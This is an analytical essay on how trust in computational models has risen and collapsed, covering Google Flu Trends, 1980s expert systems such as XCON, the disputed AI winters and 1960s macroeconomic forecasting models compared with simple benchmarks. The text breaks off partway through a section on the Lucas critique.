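# Boom and backlash in trust in computational models, and what past cycles predict for AI

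## What it means to trust a model too much or too little

A computational model is a set of rules or equations that a computer runs to predict, classify or advise. Such models produce weather and inflation forecasts, credit scores and chatbot answers. Several times, people have relied on a model more than its record justified and then turned against it, sometimes more than its failures warranted. Judging whether this is happening with artificial intelligence (AI) requires a way to tell how much trust a model deserves.

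Definitions of a model vary in breadth. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a report on how scientists and engineers check simulations, defines a model as a representation of some portion of the world in a form that people can readily manipulate. The *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with other US bank regulators, covers only complex quantitative methods that rest on statistical, economic or financial theory. It excludes software that merely follows fixed rules, as well as generative AI, on the grounds that the technology is too new and fast-changing. A historical comparison needs the broader definition because the commercial AI of the 1980s consisted largely of fixed rules.

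### Trust as reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's influential review of how people work with automatic systems, describes trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it. Historical records are better evidence of behaviour than of attitudes, so "trust" here means reliance, or how far people let a model's output determine their decisions.

How much people trust a machine often doesn't match how much they rely on it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and still have no time to switch it on. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet revised their judgements by similar amounts after advice from either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,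 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured whether people followed an AI's good advice and rejected its bad advice. It warns that ratings of trust do not show whether people do this. Opinion polls about AI therefore need careful reading, since a respondent who reports distrust may use the technology every day.

Most philosophers would find this definition incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat trust as reliance "plus some extra factor", which generally concerns why the other party would be willing to do what one relies on them to do. An equation has no willingness and cannot betray anyone, but the company or agency that vouches for it can. Some of the anger after a model fails is directed at the people who vouched for it.

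### Comparing reliance with accuracy

Overtrust means relying on a model more than its demonstrated accuracy for that use justifies. Overcorrection means relying on it less than that accuracy justifies after a failure or disappointment. Lee and See give examples of both too much and too little reliance. When the automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The mill operators relied too little on the controllers, but they were overcorrecting only if an earlier failure had put them off.

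How much to trust a model depends on how accurate it is compared with the alternatives. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) describes over-reliance as trusting an AI that performs worse than the user would alone, and under-reliance as not using an AI that performs better. A model with large errors can still be worth relying on if every available alternative has larger ones.

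Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put the idea into a formula. They look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree, since agreement does not reveal whom the person followed. Reliance, γ, is the probability that the person then goes with the AI:

γ = Pr(final choice = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own)

A person over-relies if their γ is higher than that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, the AI is right on 80 of them, and nothing in the questions shows which 80. The best policy is to follow the AI every time, even though this leads to 20 mistakes that will each look like misplaced trust afterwards. Someone who sees a few of those mistakes and starts following the AI only half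 the time, at random, will be right on about 50 questions instead of 80. A single bad outcome is therefore weak evidence of overtrust, and reacting to it can do more damage than the error did.

No historical record allows such a clean calculation, because nobody logged each time a finance ministry disagreed with its model. The surviving evidence of spending, regulations and published forecasts is less detailed, so judgments about past overtrust are rough.

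A model can also be accurate for one task and poor for a similar one. *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2012 report, gives the example of a model of gravity and air resistance, fitted to the fall times of bowling balls, baseballs and basketballs dropped from up to 60 metres. The model is then used to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres. The experiments included no softballs and no drops from that height, and a softball's surface differs from that of the other balls, so a good record on basketballs gives only limited support to the new prediction. The committee concluded that calling a model simply "validated" is unjustified, and that the claim has to name the quantity, the accuracy and the range of conditions. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve guidance for banks, even a sound and accurate model carries high risk if people misapply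 it.

The same goes for trust in AI, which Everett and colleagues reduce to the question "Trust which AI to do what?" They cite a survey of 48,340 people in which almost half were willing to trust AI overall, but respondents trusted it more in healthcare than in human resources. There is no single level of accuracy to compare with trust averaged over such different uses.

A model can lose popularity without people coming to trust it too little. Customers may leave because something better has arrived, or because the model never worked well enough to justify its price. Press coverage may fade because the model is no longer new, as in the "hype cycle" that consultants draw for new technologies. If people relied on a model far more than its accuracy justified, they may still rely on it too much after a steep decline. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, in *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*,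 argued that more trust is not a sensible aim in general, and that people should want trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

### Naive benchmarks and backtests

Backtests and naive benchmarks make it possible to compare trust in a model with its accuracy. A backtest compares a model's past predictions with what happened. A naive benchmark is a very simple forecast, such as "no change", that a model must beat to be worth using. The table below uses invented figures for a model that estimates the percentage of doctor visits due to flu. The true figure was 2.0% in the week before the table starts.

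| Week | Actual (%) | Model (%) | Model's error | "Same as last week" (%) | Benchmark's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Average | | | 0.50 | | 0.32 |

The model looks impressive on a chart, because it rises and falls with the real figures. It still loses to a rule that anyone could apply without a computer. Relying on it in place of that rule would be overtrust. But the model's error is nearly constant, and subtracting 0.5 from each estimate cuts the average error to 0.04, far below the benchmark's. Throwing the model away would waste real information. (The correction comes from hindsight, so it would need its own test on later weeks.)

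Many models pass such a test easily. The National Academies chapter compares official forecasts of daily high temperatures in Norman, Oklahoma, with the rule that tomorrow will be like today. The simple rule came within 14°F of the actual high 90% of the time, while the National Weather Service forecasts came within 6°F equally often.

Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity in the United States from what people typed into Google's search engine. Its builders drew 45 variables from 50 million search queries, and in a test on data from 2007 and 2008 the estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. The system then missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) recounts that by February 2013 the press was reporting estimates more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Google revised the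 system several times and shut it down in 2015.

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, later ran the backtest over the system's whole life, from March 2007 to August 2015. Google's estimates missed the official figure by 0.38 percentage points on average, while simply repeating the most recent week's figure missed by 0.20. But health authorities revise their figures after first publication, and a fair backtest should use only the figures forecasters had at the time for the benchmark. With first-published figures, the gap narrowed but the simple rule was still more accurate, missing by 0.27 points against Google's 0.42.

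That result justified less trust in the raw estimates, but concluding that searches carry no information about flu would be an overcorrection. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) built a statistical correction from the previous three weeks of Google estimates and official figures. It cut the squared error by 44% overall, and by 80% in the 2012–13 season, when the raw estimates were far off. The corrected estimates were also closer to the final official figures than the partial reports that health officials had in real time.

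The choice of benchmark and error measure can change whether a model is judged to perform well. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven AI models that predict how a cell responds when researchers alter its genes, and found that none beat deliberately simple formulas. A later review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, cites newer comparisons in which such models do better on some measures, and treats the question as unsettled. It recommends choosing the measure that fits the intended application.

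### Four things people trust

Someone who says "I trust the model" may be relying on the model itself, on the inputs fed to it, on the test that showed it works, or on the institution that vouches for it. Google Flu Trends had trouble with all four. The model had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, so it missed an outbreak that began outside the usual season. The inputs may have shifted when news reports led healthy people to search for flu out of curiosity. The test relied on correlation, which doesn't detect a constant error. Katsikopoulos and colleagues note that predictions of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with outcomes of 12, 13, 14 and 15. The institution, Google, kept the search terms private, so outsiders who accepted the estimates had to trust the company's account of how it made them.

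The distinction matters because each failure calls for a different repair. Earlier guidance from the FDIC (2024), the agency that insures US bank deposits, separated the part of a model that takes in data and assumptions from the part that turns them into estimates. When the data are bad, modelers need better data but can keep equations that are sound. A bad test is harder to repair because it leaves people unsure how accurate the model ever was. If an institution has misled people, they may stop believing what it says about its good models too.

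An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it behaves, and its result is a measurement of the system. A company may rely on an AI system to write software, while a regulator relies on an evaluation of that system to decide whether its release is safe. The quality of the system and the accuracy of the evaluation are separate, so a capable system can still get a misleading score. The historical comparison therefore concerns trust in measurements as well as trust in machines. Some AI evaluations are also harder to check. A flu estimate can be compared with the official figure within days, but it may be years before any event could contradict an evaluation that finds a low risk of some rare disaster.

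### Four historical cases and three questions

Expert systems were programs that applied if-then rules to tasks such as diagnosing infections or configuring computers. Engineers drew the rules from interviews with specialists. Companies invested heavily in these systems in the 1980s, but many had abandoned them by the early 1990s.

Large macroeconomic models describe a national economy through equations whose coefficients economists estimate from past data. Governments relied on these models in the 1960s, but confidence in them fell in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together.

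Bank risk models estimate how much a bank could lose on its investments. They commonly report value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only on a stated share of days, such as 1%. Regulators let large banks use these estimates to help set how much capital they must hold to absorb losses. In 2007 and 2008, losses at several banks exceeded their VaR far more often than the models implied.

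Climate models use the physics of the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice to project how the Earth warms as greenhouse gases accumulate. Critics have said for decades that the models overestimate warming, and researchers can now check the oldest projections against measured temperatures.

VaR is the most similar of these to an AI evaluation, because both measure risk and outsiders use both to decide how much freedom an institution should have.

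The same three questions apply to every case: who trusted the model, what broke that trust, and whether the reaction fit the failure. Money spent, rules rewritten and decisions handed over are stronger evidence of trust than enthusiasm in newspapers. Trust may break because of a problem with the model, its inputs, how it was tested or the institution behind it. Sometimes the cause is political, with no failure of accuracy. Judging the reaction requires knowing how accurate the model was before and after trust fell, compared with a naive benchmark where one exists, and what people relied on instead.

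## Expert systems: the record of companies and conferences

An expert system keeps its if-then rules separate from its inference engine, the program that selects and applies the rules relevant to each case. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed specialists, then ran candidate rules on test cases. When the system gave a wrong answer, they traced the error to the rule responsible and went back to the specialist.

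Three invented rules for checking computer orders show how the reasoning works:

1. If the order includes a disk drive and no disk controller, add a controller.
2. If the order includes a controller and the cabinet has no free slot for it, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet and only one power supply, add another power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose cabinet is already full. At first only rule 1 applies, so the engine adds a controller. Rule 2 then applies, so the engine adds a cabinet, and rule 3 adds a power supply. The engine stops because no more rules apply. It can also print the chain in reverse as an explanation: the power supply was added for the cabinet, the cabinet for the controller, and the controller for the disk drive. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), an MIT thesis on the AI companies of the 1980s,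 reports that designers learned early on that users distrusted answers that came without an explanation.

If the manufacturer brings out a disk drive with a built-in controller, rule 1 still applies, and the customer pays for a controller, a cabinet and a power supply that serve no purpose. The program doesn't warn anyone that its rules weren't written for the new drive. Someone has to notice the mistake, rewrite rule 1 and check that the change hasn't broken the other rules.

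### XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation

The best-known commercial expert system checked orders at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a maker of minicomputers. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were one of a kind, and staff had to check each one for missing or incompatible parts. DEC had tried and failed to automate this work with ordinary software. John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, built a rule-based program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON.

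McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) prints one of the real rules. It has eight conditions, including the type of circuit board and the number of free slots, and a single action. When two rules applied and one was a special case of the other, the engine chose the more specific one. A typical order took about 1,000 steps.

DEC tested the program in October and November 1979 on its 50 most recent orders. Six specialists checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order and about an hour on most of the others. They found 12 mistakes, so the program configured at least 38 of the 50 orders correctly. Ten of the mistakes concerned details that human configurers did not work out at all. The specialists thought the program would probably do better than people, whose attention lapses, but no human team configured the same 50 orders for comparison.

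The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that XCON's first release had 480 configuration rules. McDermott gives about 750, as does the DEC engineer Polit in *R1 And Beyond*, perhaps because they counted every rule in the program. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, but it also sold computers to AI developers and so had a reason to publicise a success. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, give a lower figure of $25 million for XCON, and report that it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95–98% accuracy. The number of orders is better evidence of trust than the savings, because it shows how often DEC used the program's output.

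XCON needed constant attention. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. Even if each of them cost $200,000 a year, the total would have been about $12 million, well below the savings that DEC reported. In a reader's comment on *AI memories*, an industry analyst's memoir on Software Memories, someone who helped move XCON from the university to DEC recalls that new rules often sent the program into endless loops. Programmers added a counter to force the rules to run in a fixed order, which undid much of the promise that the engine would choose the best rule by itself. The commenter still thought XCON was "quite useful".

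DEC's trust in XCON looks mostly justified, because the company tested the program before relying on it, used it for a narrow job and kept correcting it.

### From one success to an industry

Almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems cited XCON, but its success was weak evidence about other tasks. McDermott, its developer, admitted to some luck. The project had nearly started with an older DEC product line, the PDP-11, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. He thought DEC would probably never have adopted the program if it had started there. At a conference in 1984, an audience member asked for examples of working expert systems other than XCON and said "I don't see any." McDermott named several, but could not say how much their owners used them or how much the systems saved.

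In *Implications for AI Research*, a conference paper that compares the expert systems boom with the present one, Senator (2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Phillips collected forecasts from 1986 that put the AI industry's 1990 revenue at between $2 billion and $12 billion. Actual revenue was about $400 million, so the forecasts were 5 to 30 times too high. Phillips warns that reputable magazines printed very different revenue figures for the same year, but inconsistent records are unlikely to explain even a fivefold gap.

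Sales figures show what companies bought, but not whether they relied on it. According to Phillips, companies put very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s into service. A manager who bought the software and never used it had trusted the seller's claims, but had not relied on the program's advice to make any decisions. With trust defined as reliance, much of the boom was trust in what expert systems would become, and only a little was trust in systems that already worked.

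Governments spent heavily too. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year, $500 million programme to develop new computers and AI software. *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) describes how Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor and co-founder of two expert system companies, praised the project at its launch in Tokyo and then toured American computer science departments to warn of the threat it posed. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began the Strategic Computing Initiative, a ten-year, billion-dollar programme that included self-driving military vehicles. Haigh writes that its planners assumed existing methods for expert systems, language and vision would be ready for large-scale use once computers became faster. Britain and the European Community also started programmes.

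Garvey argues that politicians backed these programmes because they feared Japan, although the Japanese project had no plans for commercial products. Public spending is therefore an ambiguous measure of trust here, because a legislator could doubt that expert systems worked well and still vote for the funding in case Japan made them work.

Some researchers were already uneasy. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote XCON) described a worst case for the next five years. Strategic Computing would collapse, Japan would withdraw, every startup would fail, large companies would lose interest, and researchers would rename their projects to avoid the word "AI". He said some people called this the "AI Winter",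 but he did not think it or a milder version was very likely.

XCON's author disagreed with the premise, arguing that customers who received something useful, though less than they had hoped for, would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected many failures, but also enough successes to keep government money flowing. Haigh judges that by the end of the decade the collapse was happening just as Drew McDermott had described. That overstates the match a little, since the four best-known startups all still existed in some form when Phillips wrote in 1999. The panel is famous because McDermott's scenario came close to happening, but he had thought it unlikely, so the panel does not show that insiders foresaw the bust.

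### Why the industry collapsed

Expert systems were brittle, meaning their answers became unreliable at the edge of what their rules covered. The former XCON worker recalls that rule-based programs for diagnosing computer network faults in the mid-1990s gave absurd answers to problems only slightly beyond their rules. Senator adds that the programs could not learn and coped badly with incomplete information. These were faults in the models, and buyers who expected something close to a human specialist had overestimated them.

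Even an accurate expert system could cost more to maintain than it was worth. DEC estimated that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, according to Wright (1993). The engineers who first took over the program knew little about AI and needed about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain it. DEC then set up a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, and few companies could afford anything similar. Haigh observes that businesses bought software to automate expertise, then found they had to hire new experts to maintain it.

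Cheaper computers ruined another part of the industry. Symbolics and its competitors sold Lisp machines, which were expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used. By the late 1980s, general-purpose workstations and personal computers could run similar software for much less. Phillips found that companies whose products ran in standard languages from the start, such as Neuron Data, did better than those that stayed with Lisp. Customers who replaced Lisp machines with cheaper computers had not necessarily lost trust in expert systems.

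Budget cuts did further damage. DARPA had accounted for a large share of the AI market, and startups from university laboratories depended on its contracts. DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987 and later moved its computing money towards high-performance machines. Disappointing results were part of the reason, although the speech recognition work had gone well. Haigh also points to general budget cuts under the Reagan administration.

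The collapse in sales and funding therefore exaggerates the loss of trust in the programs' answers. Of the reasons for the collapse, only brittleness shows that people had expected the programs to be more accurate than they were. A company that gave up an expert system because of its upkeep may have judged its accuracy correctly.

### Rules under other names

The reaction against expert systems was a reasonable correction, because companies dropped the name and the stand-alone product but many kept the rules where they worked. Senator notes that rule processing became a feature of Oracle and other database systems. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that programmers in the 1990s called the same basic idea "business logic", and that rules became central to network security. An analyst writing on Software Memories remembers successes in credit decisions at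 American Express and in airline scheduling and maintenance.

The renaming began before the bust. At the 1984 panel, an employee of a very large company said that its four-person AI group was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop "AI" altogether. People in the industry told Phillips that once a program succeeded, they no longer called it artificial intelligence. Because of that habit, any later count of AI products understates the technology's successes.

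Word-frequency charts show how often people mention a technology, which is an imperfect measure of how much they trust or rely on it. Haigh uses one based on a large collection of English texts. At its peak in the late 1980s, "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence", and both phrases fell steeply in the 1990s. By 2010, "artificial intelligence" appeared less than a third as often as at its peak. But the chart counts a warning about expert systems the same way as an advertisement for one. It would also show a decline if a bank renamed its expert system "business logic" and kept using it for every loan.

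Overcorrection is more plausible in research funding. Haigh reports that grants became harder to get for AI research generally, which hurt graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and recovered only in the early 2010s. Until recently, researchers on neural networks, which learn from data instead of relying on hand-written rules, preferred to call their work "machine learning", partly because of the stigma. If funders rejected this work because expert systems had disappointed them, they overcorrected, since neural networks are a different method. However, the evidence that this happened is thin. Universities kept their AI courses, and neural network research grew at its own conferences. No study seems to have compared the accuracy of abandoned expert systems with that of whatever replaced them.

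Haigh's comparison of expert systems with relational databases, which store information in linked tables, helps explain why the expert systems industry collapsed. The two technologies reached the market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas that many people thought impractical, led to impressive prototypes, won Turing Awards for their inventors and produced startups with close ties to universities. But relational databases became standard for corporate data without going through a bust, and Oracle grew into one of the world's most successful businesses.

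Large promises alone, then, do not produce a backlash. Haigh argues that expert systems met one because most companies could not build the skills to use them well. Companies new to databases also had plenty to learn, but they did not have to extract a specialist's unwritten knowledge and rewrite it whenever the products changed. Because this comparison covers only two technologies whose outcomes were already known, it can suggest a cause but cannot show how often booms end badly.

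### The disputed winter of the 1970s

Popular histories describe two AI winters, the first from about 1974 to 1980. In their account, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning report for the British government in 1973, and funding then collapsed in Britain and the United States. Garvey and Senator both repeat versions of this story, but Haigh rejects it in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023).

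The main evidence is that the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The society as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in print during the supposed winter. Haigh adds that British officials commissioned the Lighthill report to justify ending support for one laboratory, in Edinburgh, and that in 1973 the US Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work with no direct military purpose.

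Garvey's evidence comes from the laboratories that had received the most money. The roboticist Hans Moravec recalled researchers who promised too much and then saw their contracts shrink from two million dollars a year to almost nothing. The two accounts are compatible, because a few leading laboratories could have lost money while the field around them grew. People at those laboratories later wrote most of the memoirs. Membership figures are limited too, since joining a society costs little and does not show whether anyone relied on an AI program.

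The dispute matters for forecasting because people who expect a third AI winter often appeal to a regular cycle. If Haigh is right, AI has had only one broad bust, which is not enough to establish a cycle.

### The comparison with language models

Senator's paper draws a parallel between expert systems and large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. In its count of paper titles at AAAI's main conference, eight used the word "expert" in 1980 and nine did in 1982. The phrase "large language model" or its abbreviation appeared in one title in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Senator concludes that research interest is now far greater than it was in the 1980s.

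Raw counts exaggerate the difference because the conference was much smaller then. Acceptance policy also affects the counts, and AAAI (1984) partly attributed the small number of papers at that year's meeting to strict reviewing. Shares are a fairer measure, and they can be calculated from Senator's figures for a sister conference on working applications.

| Year | Papers | Titles with "expert" | Share |
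|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| 1990 | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| 1991 | 21 | 8 | 38% |
| 1992 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 1993 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1994 | 16 | 5 | 31% |
| 1995 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 1996 | 18 | 4 | 22% |

In 2025, four of the nine papers on deployed applications (44%) had language models in their titles. The share for expert systems in 1991 was 38%, and with so few papers the difference means little. The table also shows that titles track an industry's fortunes poorly. The share for expert systems was higher in 1993 than in 1989, although the market had already collapsed, and it fell to 5% in between for no obvious reason. Papers take time to appear and authors follow fashions in wording, so these counts show, at best, what researchers thought worth presenting.

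Senator proposes three ways a boom can end. In disillusionment, the technology falls short of inflated expectations and funding disappears. In realism, the boom deflates slowly as people learn what the technology does well and build it into larger systems. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator assigns expert systems to disillusionment and considers realism the best outcome for language models.

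The scheme describes booms better than it predicts them, because it gives no test for telling the three categories apart while a boom is under way. Expert systems also don't fit neatly into one category. Investors went through disillusionment, but databases and business software absorbed the rules, as Senator also describes, and that is what the paper means by realism.

The parallel between expert systems and today's AI is weakest on the causes of the earlier bust. Language models learn from large amounts of text, so nobody has to interview specialists and write down their knowledge rule by rule, the step that made expert systems so expensive. Lisp machines were made in small numbers and sold mainly to research laboratories, while AI chips come from some of the world's richest companies and work alongside other computing equipment. Senator also notes that chatbots are already widely used,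 whereas most expert systems of the 1980s never went into service.

Brittleness carries over better to language models, though in a different form. Senator notes that a language model's knowledge is extensive but uncurated, so it may be wrong, and that people can hardly examine it because it is spread across vast numbers of weights. When XCON configured an order incorrectly, a specialist could find and rewrite the faulty rule, but an engineer who finds a similar mistake in a language model has no such rule to look up.

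## Macroeconomic models: forecasts compared with simple rules

Few companies recorded how often their expert systems were right. Economic forecasts are easier to judge, because each one is a number for a stated quarter and can be checked against the official figure soon afterwards.

A large macroeconomic model of the 1960s had dozens or hundreds of equations. Some were definitions, such as the rule that total spending equals consumption plus investment, government spending and net exports. Others described behaviour, such as how much households spend out of their income, and economists had to estimate the coefficients in these equations. The modellers supplied values for outside variables, such as tax rates, and a computer solved for the other variables.

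A miniature macroeconomic model has two equations. Consumption equals 100 plus 0.6 times national income, and national income equals consumption plus 300 of investment and government spending. The only solution is an income of 1,000 and consumption of 700. If the government spends 10 more, income rises by 25, because each round of extra income leads to more consumption. Governments wanted the models largely for estimates of this kind. Real models had many more equations. The 1969 version of one built at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, had 230 equations and 104 variables whose values were set outside the model, according to *Short- and Long-Term Simulations with the Brookings Model* (Fromm, Klein and Schink, 1972).

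### The Fed-MIT-Penn model

The Federal Reserve built its model with economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Pennsylvania. *The ordinary business of macroeconometric modelling* (Backhouse and Cherrier, 2019) reconstructs the project from the participants' letters and papers. Members of Congress and economists had accused the Fed of setting policy on faith, so its research staff wanted a tool that could forecast and trace how interest rates affect spending. The academics, led by Franco Modigliani and Albert Ando, wanted to settle a dispute with Milton Friedman over whether the money supply predicts national income better than Keynesian theory does. In 1966 the two groups agreed to build one model.

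Graduate students each took a block of the economy, such as housing or wages, and worked on it for months, largely on their own. A block could fit its own data well and still produce nonsense when joined to the others. To test the combined model, the team fed its forecasts back into it for up to 38 quarters, and the results often exploded. A run of 32 quarters that stayed close to the historical data counted as a major achievement.

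The two groups also disagreed about what made an equation good. In March 1968 Frank de Leeuw of the Fed found that the model tracked the economy better with less weight on current income in its consumption equations. Modigliani objected that current income belonged in those equations on theoretical grounds. The Fed's staff considered a better fit reason enough to change an equation, but a model changed in this way could not be used to settle an argument about theory.

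Policymakers relied on the model much less than its size suggests. William McChesney Martin, who chaired the Fed until 1970, and his successor, Arthur Burns, were both extremely sceptical of such models. Staff members recalled that Burns had them write the middle option in a key policy document to match the policy he already preferred. Lyle Gramley, a senior Fed economist, supported the project but did not trust its forecasts, and Ando was not optimistic about them in the short run.

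Businesses showed more trust by paying for forecasts from large models, which several firms sold. In 1979, the publisher McGraw-Hill bought one of those firms, Data Resources, for more than $100 million.

### Add factors

Forecasters rarely published the equations' unadjusted results. For example, if consumption had been running above the consumption equation's estimate for several quarters, they added a constant to that equation before solving the model. Economists called these constants "add factors" or "intercept adjustments", and called the practice "fudging". In the two-equation example, an add factor of 10 in the consumption equation raises forecast income from 1,000 to 1,025.

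Add factors could make forecasts much more accurate. In *Comparisons of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974) re-ran the forecasts that two groups had made in the late 1960s. One group used the Wharton model, from the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and the other worked at the Office of Business Economics (OBE), part of the US Commerce Department. The main target was gross national product (GNP), the measure of national output then in use, which was roughly $850 billion a year. Wharton's forecasts of the next quarter's GNP missed by $3.8 billion on average, but would have missed by $28.7 billion without add factors.

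Most of that gap came from equations that kept underestimating wages, and therefore disposable income and consumption. A mechanical rule that corrected each equation by its recent average error cut the miss to $9.6 billion, achieving about three quarters of the forecasters' improvement. The forecasters' judgement supplied the rest, and they also had early news because the quarter was already half over when they made the forecast.

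Those forecasts had relied on guesses about the outside variables. When Haitovsky and colleagues replaced the guesses with the true values but kept the forecasters' add factors, Wharton's error rose from $3.8 billion to $6.0 billion and OBE's from $2.1 billion to $4.4 billion. A sound model should do better with correct inputs. The forecasters probably already had a good idea of where the economy was heading and chose add factors that made the model's output match it. *Assessing Applied Econometric Results* (Christ 1993) recounts the economist Paul Samuelson's joke about opening the black box that produced such forecasts and finding only Lawrence Klein, who built the Wharton model.

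### How simple rules performed

The same researchers compared both models with several simple rules. "Same change" predicts that GNP will grow by as many dollars as it did in the previous quarter. An autoregression extrapolates GNP from its own past values. The St. Louis equation is a small formula from one of the Fed's regional banks, inspired by Friedman's views on money. The figures below are average errors, in billions of dollars, for forecasts made between 1966 and 1969.

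| Method | Wharton, 1 quarter ahead | Wharton, 2 quarters | OBE, 1 quarter | OBE, 2 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast as issued | 3.8 | 7.8 | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| Same add factors, true outside values | 6.0 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| Same change | 3.6 | 7.5 | 3.1 | 7.3 |
| Autoregression | 4.2 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| St. Louis equation | 3.4 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| No change | 15.4 | 30.7 | 16.8 | 34.4 |

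(The simple rules have different errors in the two halves of the table because the Wharton and OBE tests covered slightly different periods.)

Almost any method beats the "no change" rule when GNP grows every quarter, and the models beat it easily. The issued forecasts were about as accurate as the "same change" rule, except that OBE's beat it one quarter ahead. The models did worse when the test replaced the forecasters' guesses about outside variables with the true values, which should have made the forecasts more accurate.

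The models did better in other comparisons. In forecasts a year ahead, OBE's model missed real GNP, which excludes inflation, by $5.8 billion, while the autoregression and "same change" each missed by more than $9 billion. The forecasts both groups issued were also mostly more accurate than those of economists who relied on judgement. Wharton's average error for the next quarter's GNP was 55% to 86% as large as the errors of three groups of such economists. But the late 1960s had no recession, and Wharton's errors were much larger when the researchers simulated 1953 to 1961, which had three.

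*The Prediction Performance of the FRB-MIT-PENN Model of the U.S. Economy* (Nelson, 1972), the best-known test, compared the Fed's own model with extrapolations that used only each variable's past values. *Forecasting with Econometric Methods* (Armstrong, 1978), a review, reports that the extrapolations were more accurate, even though the model was given the actual values of its external variables. The review also notes that none of the eight studies of this type, including Nelson's, claimed a statistically significant difference. Nelson's result is therefore better evidence that the Fed's model had no clear advantage than that it was worse.

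*The Predictive Performance of Quarterly Econometric Models of the United States* (Cooper, 1972) compared the forecasts of seven models with extrapolations. Published forecasts had covered different periods and relied on different data, so Cooper re-estimated every model on the same data and left out the forecasters' judgement. Armstrong also counts this among the studies in which extrapolation performed better. Econometricians responded at length with ways to improve the models' forecasts, but made no similar effort to improve the extrapolations.

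Armstrong found 16 published comparisons between econometric models and other methods for forecasts made without any knowledge of the future. The models did better in six, worse in seven and about the same in three, and they were not significantly more accurate in any. Yet 20 of the 21 econometricians who completed a survey Armstrong sent out in late 1975 thought that econometric methods gave more accurate short-term forecasts. Their average confidence was about 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. The sample was small and not random, and the survey measured belief in the methods' accuracy rather than reliance on their forecasts.

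Forecasts from the models later improved, though perhaps only because people got better at using them. Christ summarises studies from the 1980s by Stephen McNees, which found that adjusted forecasts from several models were usually more accurate than a benchmark Nelson had designed. The adjusted forecasts' average error for GNP was about 0.8% one quarter ahead, 2.2% a year ahead and 4% two years ahead. The adjustments, called add factors, helped in most cases, although forecasters usually made them too large. A business that cancelled its subscription in the 1980s because of the 1972 tests would probably have overcorrected, unless it had found a better statistical method.

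### The Lucas critique

Robert Lucas of the University of Chicago raised a different objection in 1976. Relationships estimated under one policy can change when the policy changes, because people adapt. The effect is easiest to see in an economy with a single rule:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

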